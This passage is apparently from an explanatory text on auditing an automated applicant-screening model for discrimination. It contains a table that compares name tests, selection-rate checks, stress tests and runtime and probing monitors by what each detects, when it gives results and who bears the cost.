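For this company, the name test is the best way to catch a change in the model, and the monitor is the best protection against an unexpected change in applicants. The table compares these checks with the others in this section.

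| Check | What it can detect | Earliest result | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched applications | The effect of changing a name or another detail | Before launch | The developer, who has to build realistic cases |
| Selection rates on stored applications | A gap between groups, if future applicants are similar | Before launch | The developer, and later applicants if they turn out to be different |
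| Stress test on altered populations | A gap that would follow from a change the tester has allowed for | Before launch | The developer |
| Runtime monitor | A gap among real applicants, whatever its cause | After hundreds or thousands of decisions | The applicants whom the program has already refused |
| Probing monitor | Unequal treatment of a real applicant and a similar invented one | Before the decision takes effect | The company, which pays for computing and for staff to review alarms |
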